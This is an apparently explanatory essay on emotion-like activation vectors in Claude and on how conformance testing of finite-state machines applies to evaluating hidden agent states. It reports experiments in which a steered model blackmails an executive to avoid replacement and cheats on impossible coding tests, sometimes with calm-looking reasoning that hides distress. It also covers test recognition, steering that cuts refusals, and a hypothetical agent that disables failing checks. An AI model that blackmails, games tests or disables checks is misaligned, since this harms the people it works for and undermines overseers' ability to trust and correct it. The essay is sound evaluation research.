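A vector built from stories might detect only the vocabulary of a certain kind of story. To rule this out, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which almost only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading just before the model's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another, a cheerful user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading showed no clear difference between the two doses in the early layers, but it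 was higher for 8,000 milligrams in the later layers. The user expressed no fear in either prompt, so the readings must reflect the danger of the situation.

The two directions along which the vectors vary most also roughly match valence and arousal, two dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions. The first accounts for 26 percent of the variance and runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The second accounts for 15 percent and roughly separates calm emotions from excited ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, positions along the first direction correlate at 0.81 with rated valence, and positions along the second correlate at 0.66 with rated arousal. The first direction therefore shares about two-thirds of its variance with the valence ratings, and the second shares less than half with the arousal ratings.

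This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers expected that a simple model of word meanings might produce something similar, and Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models*. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and averaged them over each story, ignoring word order. Another model had written the stories from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions. The averages identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 percent of stories on new topics, compared with 8 percent for a uniform guess. Banning the word "desperate" still leaves words about the arrests, debts and lost jobs that tend to appear near it, so reading an emotion off a model's activations may show only that the text contains such words. As Barenholtz points out, averaged word vectors can't test the rising-dose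 prompts and have no bearing on the steering results, so the case for an emotion-like state in Claude rests mainly on those.

The pattern extends beyond Claude. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had never been trained as an assistant. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72 and held up across layers and sets of emotions. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. The result supports the idea that a model acquires these representations from predicting text. Word-by-word readings call for caution, however, because the vectors find emotional passages more reliably than they locate the emotion within them. Among the passages with the highest readings, 148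 documents contained the emotion word itself, and the reading peaked on that word in only 9.

### Blackmail and impossible code

To test whether the vectors affect serious misbehavior, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude play Alex, an AI agent with access to a company's email. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In a similar scenario, the reading on the "desperate" vector rose as the model counted the minutes left and reasoned its way to blackmail, then fell when it returned to ordinary email.

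The second experiment used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to sum 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, about a fifth of the time the programming language's built-in function needs. The lists in the tests all contained evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can sum almost instantly. The model could admit that the target was out of reach or exploit this coincidence. One cheating solution checked ten entries for even spacing and then applied the formula, so it would have silently given wrong totals for lists that broke the pattern later. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" reading rose with each failed attempt and subsided once the cheating solution passed the tests.

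These readings show only that desperation and misbehavior occur together. The researchers therefore steered the model by subtracting a vector to push it away from an emotion. A strength of 0.05 means the steering vector is 5 percent as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail in the replacement scenario | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
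| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 percent when steered towards it at the same strength. For "calm", cheating fell from about 65 percent to 10 percent over the same range. These figures compare two steered extremes, so they overstate how much desperation raises cheating above the model's normal rate.

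Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the 22 percent blackmail rate to a suite of scenarios in their summary for Anthropic's website, but to this one scenario in the full paper. If each rate came from 50 runs, the number they used for each prompt in a related analysis, a result of 0 percent would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent. They also used an early, unreleased version of the model, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The final version's behavior in this scenario is therefore poor evidence about what it would do in a situation it believed to be real.

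Counting only blackmail would also have hidden some of the worst behavior. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, because at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same effect. An evaluator who measured only the blackmail rate could conclude that extreme anger was safer than moderate anger.

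A model's text may not reveal desperation. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning filled with capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered it towards "desperate" on the summing task, it cheated just as often, but its reasoning read as composed and methodical, with no signs of distress for a reviewer to find. Sofroniew and colleagues add that training a model to suppress emotional language might teach it to conceal the state without removing it, which would make the state even harder for a reviewer to detect.

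No single setting was safe on every measure. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. Steering away from "calm" made it harsher. Evaluators also can't assume that the unpleasant emotions are the dangerous ones, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and reducing "nervous" increased it. In those less nervous runs, the model expressed few moral reservations.

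It is less clear how steering produces these effects. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modest explanation called lexical mediation. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different emotional region from words like "sure", so steering makes one group more likely, which changes whether the model refuses. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, raising arousal cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87 percent to 5 percent. The explanation suits refusals because the first word can determine whether the model complies. It seems to fit long reasoning that ends in cheating less well, although no one has ruled it out there. The vector might also represent a kind of situation, such as an approaching deadline that can't be met honestly, rather than an emotion.

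The effects may not carry over from one model to another, so an evaluator can't assume that a setting that makes one model more agreeable will do the same to another. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, raising arousal increased sycophancy, whereas in Claude the "calm" vector increased it. These results don't strictly conflict, because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal and the tests were different.

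### A signal that follows the text

The vectors have some of the properties that define an affect-like state. They vary in strength, they fall along a scale from pleasant to unpleasant, and each can influence several kinds of decision. Sofroniew and colleagues set the state directly by steering, so they did not test whether failures at one task make the model cheat at an unrelated one. The remaining property is persistence, and the evidence suggests that the vectors lack it.

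The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. While the model reads a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion. Just before the model replies, they shift to the emotion of the coming reply. Readings at that point correlated with the reply's emotion at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. If Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotion and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. The model also has a separate set of vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the researchers found nearly the same vectors when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

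The researchers also searched directly for a lasting mood. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it, write a story, discuss other people or talk about something neutral. They then trained a probe to identify the character's emotion from the model's activations in all these cases. The probe was right 71 to 83 percent of the time in most conditions, but only 39 percent when the topic was neutral, where a lasting mood would have mattered most. Both results were well above chance, which was about 7 percent. But when the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

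Claude could stay in character as a worried assistant for a whole conversation by reconstructing the assistant's apparent mood from earlier text whenever it becomes relevant. For each position in the text, a transformer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later positions can use. Attention compares a query computed at the current position with the earlier keys and retrieves the matching values. The researchers saw something similar in sentences about two people in different moods. When the text referred to one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion returned in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. If the assistant's mood works this way, it resembles the dormant grief that Sloman describes, which surfaces when something reminds the person of the loss.

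*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) shows that smaller models retain information about a user's emotion, but not that they have moods of their own. A probe could still detect the emotion of a user's opening message hundreds of tokens into the model's reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, and joy faded quickly. This persistence is expected, because attention lets the model draw on the opening message throughout its reply. The probe may also have inferred the user's anger from the reply itself, since replies to angry users are usually soothing throughout.

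A low reading at one moment therefore doesn't guarantee a low reading at the next. Suppose an agent fails a task five times, stops to write a cheerful birthday message, and then returns to the task. Its "desperate" reading could stay low throughout the message and jump when the failures become relevant again. An evaluator learns the most from a reading taken just before the decision being tested.

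### Replaying the state

If the model rebuilds its emotional state from the text, an evaluator can restore that state by supplying the same text again. This holds even if the search missed a lasting mood, which Sofroniew and colleagues suggest may be nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values. A transformer computes all its internal states from its context and fixed parameters, so the same model given the same context will reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences.

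The replay has to include the model's whole context, including any private reasoning that was still in it. A log of what the user saw may leave out much of this. Programs that run long tasks often replace older text with a summary. The evaluator then has to replay the summary, because the full history would put the model in a different state.

A replay restores the state but may not reproduce the action, because the model still samples its words. If a state leads to blackmail 22 percent of the time, there is about a 29 percent chance that five replays will show no blackmail, and about an 8 percent chance that ten will show none.

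External memory is the main exception. If an evaluator replayed only the dialogue from the experiment by Subaharan, the stored mood would start at its default value and the agent could behave differently. A notes file or a database of past sessions creates the same problem. For a single turn, the evaluator must either restore the stored data as it was at that point in the dialogue or copy the exact prompts the program built from it. A longer test requires the stored data itself.

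States that an experimenter creates by steering are a second exception. Steering changes the activations from which the model computes its keys and values, and the transcript doesn't record that change. If a model steered toward desperation cheats while writing calm prose, an unsteered copy that reads the transcript will have the failures and the cheating in its context, but not the added desperation.

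### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and are caused by underlying representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to the word "functional". They don't require an emotion to involve a body, a face or conscious feeling, but they argue that emotions have two functions in living things and that Claude shows only part of the first.

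The first function is to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude picks up emotional significance in context, but they see its having one consistent vector per emotion as a reason to doubt that it has an emotion-like state. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a large review of brain-imaging studies found no consistent brain region for each emotion. They think a fixed "fear" vector resembles the meaning of the word "fear" more than an episode of fear.

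Anthropic can reasonably reply that its procedure averages over more than a thousand stories per emotion, so it would return a single direction even if individual episodes varied widely. A vector is also a pattern spread over many units, not a dedicated region. Anthropic describes the vectors as representing emotion concepts, so the two sides are closer on that point than the dispute suggests.

The second function is to reorganize how the whole system works. A frightened person attends to less, decides faster and prepares to act, and the change lasts for the length of the episode. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in Claude. Each pass through the network performs the same fixed sequence of operations, and an emotion vector influences the output in the way any other feature of the context does. (They attribute the rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 percent to more desperation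 and less calm combined, but Sofroniew and colleagues got it from the "desperate" vector alone.)

This is the stronger objection, and Anthropic's data are not enough to answer it fully. Sofroniew and colleagues largely concede the point about persistence, but reply that persistence may be the wrong thing to demand of a transformer, which can look up the past when needed instead of keeping a state going. On reorganization, Anthropic could answer that a fixed sequence of operations doesn't imply fixed processing. Where a transformer directs its attention depends on its activations, so a change in an emotion vector could change which earlier text the model consults. An agent can also decide faster or slower by writing less or more reasoning before it acts. In some steered transcripts the model cycles frantically through options, and in others it shows no moral scruples, which hints at such changes.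 But the experiments measured outcomes, not attention or the length of deliberation, so Goldenberg and Gross also go beyond the evidence when they write that there is "no narrowing of attention".

Part of the disagreement is about whether to call the state an emotion. Evaluators don't need to settle this, because a vector that appears to represent desperation and more than triples the rate of blackmail is a hazard whatever it is called. Whether the state reorganizes the model's processing matters more for testing. If raising "desperate" makes a model use less of its context, the model could also do worse on tasks where cheating and blackmail aren't possible, and tests that count only those two behaviors would miss it.

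### Emotion without a stable character

Zare (2026) makes a different criticism in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepting that Claude has functional emotions but asking what they reveal about its future behavior. Zare draws on Aristotle's distinction between a passing emotion and a settled disposition. A brave person can feel afraid, but has a stable tendency to handle fear well. According to Zare, a system can have such a character only if it meets three further conditions: something must be at stake for its continued operation, its experiences must accumulate into a history that changes it, and it must have a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

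Zare argues that current language models fall short of all three conditions. Zare cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations grow longer, which suggests that a persona is closer to an adjustable setting than to a commitment. Zare grants that the conditions are argued for, not demonstrated. Meeting them also wouldn't make a system good, since a vicious character can be as stable as a virtuous one. The criticism still matters for testing because the same good behavior can come from a robust disposition or from a habit that depends on cues in the test.

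Anthropic can reply that it never claimed to have found a character, and that a passing state is enough to cause harm. After all, the calm and desperate runs came from the same model. That reply also supports Zare's point. If a small push along one vector can raise the blackmail rate from 0 to 72 percent, good behavior in the calm state is weak evidence of a general disposition against blackmail.

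Zare proposes experiments that could make the question less abstract. One would give an agent a real limit, such as a quota of tool calls that runs out, and compare its planning with that of an agent that only reads about such a limit. Sofroniew and colleagues provide a starting point with their finding that the "desperate" reading rose during a long programming session when Claude noted that it had already used 501,000 tokens. That observation alone can't show whether the reading rose in response to the dwindling resource or to a sentence about it.

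Another experiment is to steer the agent's internal state for a sustained period, stop, and observe whether and how it recovers. Zare warns that a return to normal alone proves nothing, because almost any system drifts back once the steering stops. The experiment must also test a second system that behaves the same in ordinary tests but acquired that behavior differently, for example through instructions instead of training. For Claude, an experimenter could also continue each run in two ways after the steering stops, once with the keys and values left over from the steered turns and once with fresh ones computed from the text. Extra cheating in only the first continuation would mean that the state had persisted somewhere outside the transcript.

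Zare's condition about history also shows where replay stops working. An external log adds text to the model's context, and an evaluator can copy that text. Zare contrasts this with memory that changes how the agent evaluates situations even when the relevant record is not in its context. An agent that learned this way, for instance by updating its own parameters after each job, would carry the effects of its past into every new conversation. To reproduce its state, an evaluator would need a copy of the agent saved at the right moment.

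## What tests can establish about a state they cannot see

Replaying an agent's context restores a state it has already been in. Evaluators also want to find states that nobody has seen, and they often can't look inside the agent. Engineers who tested electronic circuits and communication protocols had the same problem, and since the 1950s they have worked out what tests can prove about a system with a hidden state. A finite set of tests can prove that such a system behaves correctly only if the tester assumes something about how many hidden states it has or how hard they are to reach.

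### Machines with hidden states

The theory models a system as a Mealy machine, which has a finite list of states, inputs and outputs. The current state and the input together determine both the output and the next state. An invented agent with a pause button makes a small example:

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | a check fails | reports it | running |
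| running | button | shows "paused" | paused |
| paused | a check fails | logs it for later | paused |
| paused | button | shows "resumed" | running |

The output column is a deterministic state-conditioned policy, and the last column is its update rule. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. A tester can't tell equivalent states apart and doesn't need to.

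In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published thought experiments about finite-state machines. The experimenter can give a machine inputs and read its outputs, but can't open it. Suppose the experimenter knows the machine's full table but not its current state, and no two of its n states are equivalent. Moore proved that an experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs is enough to determine which state the machine is in at the end. Determining which state it started in can be impossible, because an input may move two states into the same one before their outputs differ.

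An evaluator usually doesn't have the table either. In conformance testing, which Moore also proposed, the tester has a specification, a machine that describes the correct behavior, and checks whether the real system matches it. The table above could be the specification for an agent whose real program has an unintended third state.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

Vaandrager and Melse (2025) show in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite set of tests can separate a correct system from every incorrect one. Suppose a tester restarts the system before each test and the longest test has N inputs. A faulty system could count its inputs, behave correctly for the first N and fail on the next one, so it would pass every test. Longer tests don't help, because a faulty system could always count further.

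The maintenance agent shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. If every step is a check that either passes or fails, the agent, starting from rest, enters its bad mode after six failures and first disables a check at the seventh. It would therefore pass any set of tests that restarted it every six steps.

A tester who knows how many states the system has can rule out such counters, but the search may still be too long. Moore's example was a combination lock. Each correct digit moves the lock one state forward, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. A six-digit lock with ten symbols has a million possible combinations. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis prove in *Black Box Checking* (1999) that a tester can't avoid trying most of them. Any series of fewer than a million key presses leaves out at least one six-digit sequence, and a lock with that combination would have responded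 exactly like a box that never opens. In general, a lock with n states and p symbols takes on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ inputs. If each attempt were a one-minute run of an agent, a million attempts would take almost two years.

Locks are an extreme case. Peled and colleagues also show that in almost all machines with randomly chosen transitions, every reachable state is only a few steps away, so a tester can find a fault reasonably quickly. But an affect-like state that builds up only over a run of similar events is more like a lock than a random machine. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven passing or failing checks, only seven failures in a row expose the maintenance agent's fault. If each check failed 10 percent of the time, a seven-step test would find the fault about once in ten million runs. The fault is easier to trigger than a real lock is to open, because a success only partly undoes the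 earlier failures. After five failures and one success, two more failures bring the strain to 0.704, just over the threshold.

### Sequences that reach and recognize a state

Testers build their tests from three kinds of input sequence, and the maintenance agent has a version of each.

An access sequence takes a system from its starting point into a given state. The shortest access sequence for the agent's bad mode is six failures.

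A homing sequence starts from an unknown state and lets the tester determine the system's final state, if necessary by reading the outputs along the way. For the maintenance agent, five successes in a row always restore the normal mode, because they reduce even a strain of 1 to 0.328, which is below the exit threshold of 0.4. But an agent with a strain of 0.328 needs only four failures to enter the bad mode, compared with six for an agent at rest. An evaluator who cleared the bad mode with five successes and then began the next test would therefore be testing a more fragile agent. It takes 21 successes to guarantee a strain below 0.01.

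A distinguishing sequence produces different outputs from each state, so a tester can tell from the outputs which state the system started in. One failing check is enough to identify the agent's mode, since the agent either reports the check or disables it. In the normal mode, a run of failing checks also gives a rough measure of strain. An agent at rest reports six failing checks before it starts disabling them, while an agent with a strain of 0.590 reports only two. The measure is rough because an agent with a strain of 0.05 would also report six.

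This measurement also pushes the agent into its bad mode. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, contrast distinguishing sequences with status messages, which make a system output its current state without changing it. A log of strain and mode would be a status message for the maintenance agent. Asking a language model how it feels would not be a reliable status message, because the question and answer both become part of its context and could change its state. Some machines have no distinguishing sequence, so general test methods use several sequences and restart the system before each one.

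### The W-method

In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently showed how to build a complete set of tests for a system with a limited number of extra states, a procedure now known as the W-method. *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2008) demonstrates it on a machine with two states and two inputs, and the same steps work for the pause-button agent. Here f stands for a failing check and b for a press of the button.

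The tester starts with an access sequence for each state in the specification. The empty sequence leaves the agent running, and b pauses it. Adding each input to the end of each access sequence gives f, b, bf and bb. These four sequences and the empty one form the set P, which exercises every line of the table.

The tester also needs a set W of sequences that together distinguish every pair of states. Here W contains only b, because the button produces "paused" in one state and "resumed" in the other. Following each sequence in P with b checks both the agent's output and the state it ended up in.

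If the real agent could have r more states than the specification, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to r inputs between P and W. The complete set of tests is

P · (I⁰ ∪ I¹ ∪ … ∪ Iʳ) · W,

where Iʲ is the set of all sequences of j inputs and the dots mean that the tester joins the parts end to end.

The middle part lets the tests separate states that W alone may not. If the real agent has passed the tests so far, the sequences in W divide its states into at least as many groups as the specification has states. If some group still contains two states that aren't equivalent, allowing one more input before W must split at least one group. With r extra states, at most r such splits are possible, so r inserted inputs are enough to tell apart any two states that aren't equivalent.

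If the tester assumes the pause-button agent has no extra states, the tests reduce to three runs, fb, bfb and bbb, once the tester drops any test that is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose the real agent has a hidden third state. While paused, it correctly logs the first failing check but disables the second. It passes all three runs because none contains two failing checks during a pause. Allowing for one extra state produces six runs, and one, bffb, catches the fault. Peleska calls a fault like this a time bomb.

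Testing for one more extra state doubles the number of runs for this agent. With ten inputs instead of two, it would multiply the number by about ten. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in software can double the number of states. Five such variables could turn the agent's two states into 64, and testing for the 62 extra states would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ runs.

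### Limiting the distance instead of the number of states

A fault domain is the set of possible faulty systems that a test suite is meant to rule out. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every system in the domain that passes is equivalent to the specification. The W-method's original fault domain contains every system with up to a certain number of states. Few testers who cannot see inside a system have good reason to believe that its number of states is within such a limit.

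Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption. The tester chooses a set A of histories, usually one for each state in the specification, and assumes that every state of the real system can be reached by following one of them and then applying at most k more inputs. They set no separate limit on the number of states. They prove that the W-method's existing tests are complete for this fault domain too. The guarantee also covers systems in which two histories in A wrongly lead to equivalent states, because the tests would detect that error.

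For the pause-button agent, A contains an empty history and one press of the button. The same runs rule out much larger faulty agents under the new assumption:

| k | Test runs | Most states allowed by the original guarantee | Most states allowed by the new guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 96 | 7 | 95 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 12 | 3,071 |

Vaandrager and Melse give a more realistic example, a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the original guarantee covers faulty servers with up to 57 states, and the new one covers some with as many as 9,309. The number of tests still grows exponentially with k, but a given number of tests can prove more.

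Some methods that produce smaller suites lose this benefit. For a specification of a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin, a method called SPYH produces five tests that catch any faulty turnstile with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five tests, even though each of its states is within one input of A. The sequence coin, push, coin, push exposes the fault. An evaluator who trims a test suite should therefore check which guarantee still holds.

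The choice of A strongly affects how many tests the maintenance agent needs. Suppose the specification is the one-state rule "always report a failing check". If A contains only the starting point, the bad mode is six inputs away, so k must be 6. The tester then has to try all 128 sequences of seven checks, six to reach the mode and one to see its effect. If A also contains five failures in a row, k = 1 is enough. The tester tries every sequence of two checks from each of the two starting points. That takes eight tests, one of which produces the seventh failure.

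The general theorem doesn't directly cover this second choice of A, because the theorem requires each history to lead to a different state of the specification. A simpler argument works for a one-state rule. If every state of the agent can be reached from some history in A with at most k inputs, then trying every sequence of k + 1 inputs after each history tests every input in every state. An agent that follows the rule in all these tests can't break it later.

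However, the maintenance agent doesn't fully satisfy the assumption. Its strain keeps rising with each failure, so it has states at every distance from rest. The eight tests find the bad mode because the mode's nearest state is close to A, but they can't prove that nothing worse lies further away. A second harmful mode starting at a strain of 0.95 would take 14 failures to reach, and even the 128 tests would miss it.

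Choosing A also requires guessing the right kind of history. Five failures bring the tester closer to the bad mode because failures raise this agent's strain, but five insults would not. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults lie within a small k of a sensible A. They cite experiments with an airbag controller and a train speed monitor, in which suites from the W-method and a close relative found considerably more faults than random testing, even among faults outside the suites' fault domain. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the approach to a wider class of machines, using a similar fault domain. But a proof that covers more kinds of machine still doesn't establish whether a particular agent belongs to the fault domain.

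### Building the missing model

Evaluators often have a rule that an agent must follow but no model of the agent. Peled and colleagues propose black-box checking, which builds a model while looking for violations. A learning algorithm constructs a candidate model from experiments on the agent. A model checker then searches all the paths through that model for one that breaks the rule.

If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, the tester tries it on the real system. If the real system also breaks the rule, the tester has found a fault. Otherwise, the mismatch shows that the candidate is wrong, and the algorithm uses the mismatch to build a larger candidate. If the checker finds no such path, the tester compares the candidate with the real system using the tests of Vasilevskii and Chow, allowing for more and more extra states until a mismatch appears or the tests reach the assumed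 limit.

The time needed to find a fault depends mainly on the real system's size, but the time needed to prove that there is none also depends on the maximum number of states the tester assumes. If the system has l states and the tester allows for n, the work in the final comparison grows in proportion to pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹, where p is the number of inputs, so each unnecessary state in the limit multiplies that work by p. Without a limit, the tester can run the procedure for as long as time allows. If the tester finds no violation, then either the system obeys the rule, or both the system and its shortest violation are larger than a bound that depends on the time spent.

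The learning step uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills in the system's responses. Histories with different rows must lead to different states. When the table is complete enough, the algorithm builds a candidate machine, which is then checked for a counterexample, an input sequence on which the candidate is wrong. *Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) works through a machine that accepts a sequence only if it contains an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The first candidate has two states and fails on bb, the second has three and fails on abb, and the third has four and is correct.

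On the maintenance agent, L* would start with short histories. The agent reports every failing check in them, so the first model L* proposed would have a single state in which the agent always reports. Only a counterexample with enough failures would correct that model, and finding one still requires a search for hidden states. Vaandrager and Melse describe this search as the main bottleneck in applications of model learning.

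The method works well on small devices. D'Souza reproduces Vaandrager's review of several cases. Researchers learned models of bank cards, each with four to eight states, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card. Another team built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The four-state model they learned revealed a security flaw, and a three-state model of a newer version of the reader showed that the manufacturer had fixed it.

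For language-model agents, researchers have begun to learn state machines from recorded runs. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 tasks. A language model sorted the agent's actions and their results into categories, and a learning algorithm grouped histories that led to similar futures. The result was a Markov chain, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. This grouping could reveal a hidden mode, because a strained agent would then behave differently from a calm one even after the same last action. But the recorded runs would have to include enough strained episodes for the algorithm to detect the difference.

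Other ways of grouping histories can hide a mode completely. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built machines with 7 to 43 states from twelve collections of agent runs. Their method merges all histories that end in the same activity. For the maintenance agent, it would merge the first failed check with the seventh. The resulting machine would show that the agent sometimes reports failing checks and sometimes disables them, but not that its choice depends on how many checks failed earlier.

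Cho and colleagues acknowledge that observed runs alone can't identify the true machine that produced them. They also found that a single machine built from the runs of four language models could perfectly replay the activity sequences of all four. They conclude that, within those tasks, the surrounding program shapes this structure more than the model does. An evaluator looking for an emotion-like state inside the model should therefore be wary of such a structure, because two models can follow the same paths with very different frequencies.

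### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

The W-method and black-box checking assume that the tester can reliably return the system to its starting state. Starting a new conversation doesn't reset the agent's external memory or anything it has changed in the outside world. Suppose restarting the maintenance agent reset its mode but left its strain in a file. After passing a test with five failures, the agent would restart with a strain of 0.672. In the next test it would report one failing check and disable the second, a result the tester couldn't reproduce from a true fresh start. The tester can detect such a leak by repeating a short test after several different histories, restarting the agent before each repeat. If the results depend on the history, the restart is incomplete.

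Lee and Yannakakis describe a randomized method for systems with unreliable resets, but it requires longer tests. They also assume that the system doesn't change during the experiment. That assumption may not hold for a hosted model that its provider updates, or for an agent that learns from the tests.

Another problem is that the standard tests assume determinism. In a deterministic Mealy machine, one wrong output proves that the system differs from its specification. A language model can produce the same output in two different states, so the tester has to repeat each sequence and compare how often each output occurs. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) shows that repetition alone doesn't restore the standard guarantees. The W-method and two related methods can miss faults when testers accept any output that is close enough to the expected one.

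If a tester accepts thermometer readings within 0.5 degrees of the expected value, a reading of 19.4 matches both an expected 19.0 and an expected 19.8, although those two values don't match each other. The reading therefore can't show whether the system is in the state that should produce 19.0 or the one that should produce 19.8. Hierons and Mousavi restore the guarantee by requiring sequences that separate the states more strongly. This favors testing agents in situations where a strained agent and a calm one would act very differently, since small differences in rates may not identify the state.

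Randomness also makes states harder to reach. The maintenance agent's strain depends only on whether the checks pass, which the tester controls. But a language model's own replies become part of its context, so the same user messages can lead to different states on different runs. The tester can avoid this by supplying a fixed transcript, but then the test no longer covers how the agent reaches the state by itself. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a related limit. If a hidden condition is common in use but so rare in testing that the evaluator expects to meet it only a few times, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk.

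A language model also accepts far more inputs than any of these methods can list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. Testers of other software use a mapper, a program that translates between a few abstract inputs and the many concrete ones the system accepts. For example, the abstract input "a check fails" could stand for thousands of error messages. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) gives conditions under which a complete test suite for a finite set of inputs also works for a machine with a larger input domain.

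A mapper is only safe if the inputs it groups together have the same effect on the agent's state. That is doubtful for an emotion-like state. In the Tylenol experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, changing only the dose in a user's message changed the model's "afraid" reading. A mapper that treated all those messages as "user reports a dose" would hide the effect of the dose. An evaluator can check a mapper by replacing one message with another from the same group and seeing whether the agent's later behavior changes. This check can find bad groupings, but it can't prove that the rest are good.

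Conformance testing needs a specification of the correct response to every possible history, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Black-box checking needs only a rule, and many safety rules are simple. "Always report a failing check" has one state, and "never act again after a stop request until a human allows it" has two. A clean result covers only the rule tested, so a strained agent could report every failing check and still begin to delete its logs.

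An evaluator without a written rule can use the agent's behavior at rest as the specification and look for histories that change that behavior. This would expose the maintenance agent's bad mode without anyone deciding in advance which actions were harmful. It would also flag sensible responses to repeated failures, so a person still has to judge whether each difference is a fault.

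## Bringing a state about through the agent's history

An evaluator who suspects that failure makes an agent dangerous can make the agent fail several times and then see what it does next. The failures serve as an access sequence, except that the evaluator has to guess which experiences will change the agent's state, and by how much. The evaluator also needs a comparison, because a long history may change an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to failure.

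### Two histories and one request

In a paired-history test, copies of an agent receive the same final request after different experiences. For the maintenance agent, the request could be to install an update that ends in a failing check. One copy has just failed at six steps, and another has completed six routine steps. The second history is the control, and it should be as long as the first because a long context can change a model's behavior whatever it contains. The effect of the failures is the rate of harmful actions after them minus the rate after the control history.

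A neutral history can itself affect the agent's state. For example, six routine successes would calm an already strained maintenance agent, so it helps to run a third copy with no added history.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of when models help with cybersecurity requests, uses histories that are unusually similar to each other. The neutral and failure versions share six opening messages and the final request, and differ only in a phrase about the status of the work so far. This small edit makes the comparison clean, but a single phrase may be too weak to produce a state that builds up over many failures.

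Longer neutral histories need filler. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier replies in recorded conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same models write their final answers again. Across 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until the filler was as long as the original replies, the score rose by 0.068, so its length hardly mattered there. They also reran some conversations unedited, because a model can do better the second time by chance. For the same reason, an evaluator should generate new runs for both histories rather than compare new runs with an old log.

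### Letting an experience build up

The obvious experiences to try are repeated failure, criticism, deadlines, threats of replacement, and success or praise. Success and praise are worth testing because pleasant states can also cause problems, as when a calmer Claude was sycophantic.

*Agentic Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure written into a prompt, such as a fictional emergency, from pressure that accumulates as an agent works. It attributes the second kind to the agent's interaction with its environment and doesn't equate it with a psychological state. An evaluator can produce either kind, but describing an emergency in a prompt may not affect the agent in the same way as ten failed attempts.

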